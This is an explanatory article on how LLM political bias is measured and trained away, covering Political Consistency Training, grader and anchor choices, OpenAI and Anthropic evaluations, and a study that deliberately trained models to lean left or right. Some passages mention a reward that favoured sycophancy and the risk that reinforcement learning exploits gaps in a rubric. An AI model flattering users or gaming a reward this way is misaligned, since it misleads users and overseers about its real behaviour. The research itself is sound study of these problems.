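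The prompts used to test Political Consistency Training were only partly new. One of the five request wordings, which asks the model to "Tell me how good" something is, also appeared in training. The training topics came from Wikipedia's list of controversial issues, and the paper doesn't describe removing subjects that also appear in the test. But Sentiment Consistency rose by 33 to 55 points on the four new wordings, compared with 40 points on the familiar one, so the model didn't just learn a response to one phrase.

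Results from other graders are good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one grader, although its size does. Phan and colleagues chose a different grader for the test because LLM graders differ on how much asymmetry counts as bias, and an appendix repeats the grading with three more models. If training had exploited Gemini's quirks, the gain in Sentiment Consistency should have been largest under Gemini's grading. The gain was 39 points under Gemini, 41 under GPT-5.5, 37 under Claude Opus 4.7 and 25 under DeepSeek V4 Pro. The trained model ranked first under all four graders, but the order of the other six models changed. GPT-5.5 ranked first among those six by its own grading and fourth under each of the other graders, although the gaps were small.

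All four graders used the same taxonomy of manipulation techniques, and the training grader had used it too. If the taxonomy leaves out a form of slant, or treats something harmless as manipulation, their agreement won't reveal the problem.

On Anthropic's paired prompts, which use a different rubric, the trained model's even-handedness rose from 82% to 98%, above every other model tested. This is good evidence that the gain in helpfulness isn't limited to the researchers' own rubric. It is weaker evidence about slant, because the paper describes the test as similar in construction to Helpfulness Consistency, and a model that wrote equally effective propaganda for both sides would pass.

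Two other tests measure different properties and need no grader, because the researchers calculate the results from the model's choices. In one, the model chose between American policy proposals, and the researchers placed it on an axis where Joe Biden is at −9.4 and Mitt Romney at +9.5. The model moved from −8.1 to −5.0, which is 3.1 points to the right and towards the centre. Another LLM simulated the politicians' views to produce their positions, so the axis is approximate.

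The other test asked the model to trade off outcomes for different groups of people. Before training, the value it placed on the lives of people with various political orientations typically differed from the value it placed on moderates' lives by a factor of about 28. After training, the factor was about 5. These results are the best sign of a broad change, because the training didn't include such choices. But a forced choice between policies doesn't measure whether the model's essays have become less slanted.

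No people rated the answers. Phan and colleagues present the lack of human labelling as an advantage, and it does make the training cheap, but it also means the study can't show whether liberals and conservatives would notice the improvement.

### What the anchors define as balanced

The anchors define the centre for the training reward. Suppose a topic's left anchor is at −4 and its right anchor is at +8 on a −10 to +10 axis. The midpoint is +2, so training would reward answers that lean slightly right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with lopsided anchors would learn the asymmetry as its definition of "balanced".

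An LLM audited anchors from four candidate models, checking whether each anchor leaned in the requested direction and whether the two anchors in a pair were clearly different. By that standard, 97.6% of Gemini's pairs were usable, compared with 100% of Claude Opus 4.7's, 99.4% of Grok 4.3's and 44.6% of GPT-5.5's. The paper cites the audit as the reason for choosing Gemini, although two other models did slightly better.

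This audit can catch a model that refuses to write a right-wing answer, but it doesn't measure whether the two anchors are equally far from the centre, so the pair at −4 and +8 would pass easily. The researchers suggest using anchors that people wrote and labelled, but haven't tested this. A smaller step would be to have Democrats and Republicans rate a sample of the existing anchors. If both groups agreed that one side's anchors were more extreme, the developer could replace them before training.

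### When developers train towards the ideal they test

Training and testing can overlap even when a company doesn't train on a test's exact score. OpenAI built its political bias evaluation "in order to test and train" its models. The objectivity standard in OpenAI's Model Spec shapes the whole evaluation. The company wrote reference answers to illustrate the standard, then used them to develop the rubric and check the grader's scores.

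OpenAI doesn't say in its post whether it used those scores as a reward when training GPT-5, so the 30% fall in bias may not come from optimising the scores directly. But if the company trained GPT-5 to follow the Model Spec by any method, the fall mainly shows that the training worked as intended. It doesn't show that readers find the answers less slanted. OpenAI also applied the evaluation to real ChatGPT traffic, which changed the prompts but not the rest of the method.

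Phan and colleagues' results provide some outside support. On their Sentiment Consistency measure, GPT-5 scored 42.6%, ahead of o3 at 34.7% and GPT-4o at 28.4%. They used different prompts and a different rubric, although their grader, GPT-5.5, is also an OpenAI model. The improvement doesn't seem to have lasted, since GPT-5.1 scored 31.9% and GPT-5.5 38.0%.

Anthropic describes even-handedness as "the lens through which we train and evaluate" for political bias. Since early 2024, it has used reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is answering so that nobody could identify the model as liberal or conservative. Another is explaining different perspectives instead of defending only one side's.

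Some of Anthropic's measures overlap more than others with the traits it trains for. Acknowledging opposing perspectives is close to what the traits describe, so Claude Opus 4.1's lead on that measure is weak evidence of anything beyond successful training. The even-handedness score overlaps less because the test includes requests for persuasive essays, while one of the traits is to avoid rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views.

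Changing the rubric also changes how the models rank. The table compares Anthropic's even-handedness scores with the two measures from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* for the four models that appear in both.

| Model | Even-handedness | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40.2% | 85.3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 26.8% | 74.2% |
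| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 29.8% | 59.0% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 42.6% | 86.8% |

GPT-5 ranks last on Anthropic's test and first on both others. The set-ups differed, since Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt about even-handedness, and an OpenAI model graded the other two measures. Even so, the reversal supports Anthropic's warning that very different measures of political bias might give quite different results.

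Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of good behaviour. In a later version of its system prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to end one-sided essays by presenting opposing views. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 this prompt, its Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Under their rubric, answers lose marks for discussing opposing perspectives at length when the user asked for one side. A model trained to meet one company's or research group's definition would look worse by another's, even if its developer hadn't cheated on either measure.

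### Training in a lean on purpose

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, deliberately trained models to lean left or right, so they knew which way the scores should move. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its model should behave, into a rubric of 329 items. One item scores how fully an answer develops left-leaning arguments, and another does the same for right-leaning ones. For political questions, they adjusted the reward like this:

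new reward = ordinary reward + (β/2) × σ × (right-leaning arguments − left-leaning arguments)

Here σ puts the adjustment on the same scale as the ordinary reward, and β sets its direction and strength. A positive β favours answers with fuller conservative arguments.

Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B each wrote candidate answers that varied in how strongly they argued each side, then scored their own candidates on the rubric. For each value of β, the researchers picked the highest-reward candidate for every question and fine-tuned the model on those answers.

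To test the result, the researchers had the models write new answers and had GPT-5.6 Luna rate each one from −3 (liberal Americans would view it more favourably) to +3 (conservative Americans would). Raising β shifted all three models to the right. The shift also appeared on seven groups of topics they had kept out of training, including abortion, guns and climate.

The test used a grader, topics and a question that were not used in training. Training rewarded the amount of argument for each side, while the test grader judged which side would like the answer. A model that learned to present conservative arguments at length and then rebut them might have earned a high reward, but it should have failed the test. The results are therefore strong evidence that the training moved the models' answers in the intended direction.

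They are weaker evidence about how large the shift would seem to people, because GPT-5.6 Luna predicted readers' reactions and no readers took part. Feroz and Kunst's simulated Republicans reacted to softened headlines that real Republicans barely noticed. Gaebler and colleagues could check for a similar error by asking people from both parties to rate answers from models trained with different values of β.

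The method also gave the models little opportunity to exploit the reward, because the researchers chose from a fixed set of candidates. Reinforcement learning lets a model keep searching for new ways to score well. Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether their reward would still work under reinforcement learning, and warn that training could exploit any behaviour the rubric doesn't cover.

Having separate weights let the researchers find one wrong incentive before training. The reward they had fitted to Gemma's preferences gave higher scores for sycophancy (changing a judgement to suit the user), even though the constitution discourages it. They penalized sycophancy instead, and the trained model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. In the political setting, increasing the reward for helpfulness had the side effect of making some models more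 liberal, especially versions of Gemma with a strong conservative weighting. Developers should therefore measure political shift even when they change a reward unrelated to politics.
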